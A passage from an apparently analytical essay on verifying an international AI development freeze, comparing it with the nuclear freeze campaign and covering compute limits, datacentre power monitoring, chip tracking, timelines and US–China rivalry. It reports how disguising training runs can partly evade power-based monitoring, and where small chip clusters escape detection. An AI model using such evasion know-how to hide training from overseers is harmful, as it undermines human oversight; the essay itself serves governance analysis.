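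Any fixed ceiling also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates as high as 60. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁵ operations to train today, ten times the ceiling. The time until someone could train it within the limit would be:

- at a factor of 3 a year: log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years
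- at a factor of 60 a year: log 10 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.56 years, or about seven months

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better AI methods. Forsberg's proposed freeze could have slowed the improvement of missiles by banning test flights, which the other side could see from a distance, but nobody can observe AI experiments that way.

Large runs at known sites look much easier to check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular pattern that training produces in a building's electricity use as its chips repeat the same cycle of work together. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples,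 but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. Real data centres may be messier than simulated ones, and inspectors can only meter sites they know about.

Finding every site requires finding the chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

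Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, because it needs large cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, a limit about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site would make their job harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because hidden data centres are so hard to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of known sites as possible with existing methods, except for the most demanding kinds of audit.

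Releases are the easiest to check because customers can see them. But a freeze on releases would leave companies free to build stronger models and use them privately. It also wouldn't undo the release of models whose weights (the numbers that make them work) are already public. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and says nobody has worked out how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

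Limits on internal use would require inspectors inside the companies. One such limit, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would leave time for safety tests and better security (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, thinks that is too short to stop progress from speeding up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check on research, including resident auditors, automatic code reviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Some have good precedents, such as the full-time inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power station since 1978.

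Secret AI research would be much harder to catch. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors could watch the researchers instead, since probably only tens of thousands of people can do this work, but that will help less as AI systems do more of it.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says that checking Chinese compliance would be impossible, unlike in the Cold War: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). He is probably right about small groups of chips and secret research, but too pessimistic about large training runs. Barnett notes that the superpowers accepted intrusive inspections under START despite deep distrust. An AI freeze that covered everything would, like the nuclear freeze, be easier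 to campaign for than to verify. A trial at a real data centre, with one team hiding a training run and another looking for it, would show how serious the verification problem is. Even a successful trial would offer little reassurance if someone trained a dangerous model on a few hundred chips.

### Less time

An AI treaty that took as long as the INF Treaty would probably come too late. The Central Park rally took place 26 months after Forsberg published her Call, and the INF Treaty came seven years and eight months after the Call. If Irreplaceable, which started in August 2026, moved at the same pace, its giant rally would take place in October 2028 and a treaty would follow in April 2034. Amodei's warning about more destructive agents covers the period up to September 2027. Forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033, and progress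 since then makes the earlier dates more likely.

This undermines Forsberg's plan to spend years building local support before approaching Congress. It also removes the second chance that nuclear campaigners had. West European protesters failed to stop the American missiles in 1983, but the United States destroyed them under its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. If a company trains a model that is dangerous to use, other countries may never be sure it has deleted every copy. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so campaigners may not know when they have run out of time.

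Other nuclear campaigns were much quicker. The atomic scientists turned Truman against the May-Johnson bill in about two months, and the government halted work on Sentinel about four months after the Chicago campaign began. Both campaigns opposed a particular decision by their own government, and an AI movement might affect a bill or a data centre permit just as quickly. Speed would matter less if independent evaluators found that automation was speeding up AI research only a little. If models began to produce better successors with little human help, even the 26 months it took to reach the Central Park rally would be too long.

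### More rivals

In 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union controlled nearly all the world's warheads, so a freeze between them would have stopped most of the arms race. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years. An AI freeze would therefore have to start with an agreement between the United States and China and then extend to other countries.

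Barnett thinks this is possible because the United States and China lead in AI and could each bring in their allies. The small number of chipmakers would also help the two governments put pressure on everyone else. This is plausible for the largest models but less so for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A freeze could stop developers from publishing better ones, but it could not recall copies already in circulation.

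China has its own reasons to refuse a slowdown in AI. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping did not agree on one at their summit in Washington in September 2026. The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in AI and adding electricity capacity faster than the United States, so a slowdown would hold it back just as its advantages begin to take effect. The Soviet Union refused an American freeze proposal in 1964 for much the same reason.

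Hatz's review includes a similar warning, based on the failure of the Baruch Plan, that a country will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's lead. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment because they keep chips easy to track, but those controls also help to preserve the American lead. They could therefore make an AI freeze easier to verify but also make China less willing to join it.

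Some people close to the Chinese government want to talk. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. If China and the United States each let the other inspect one of its data centres, their rivalry would look much more like the Cold War rivalry that negotiators managed. But if someone published an open-weight model that could do AI research by itself, even a firm agreement between Washington and Beijing might not hold back development for long.
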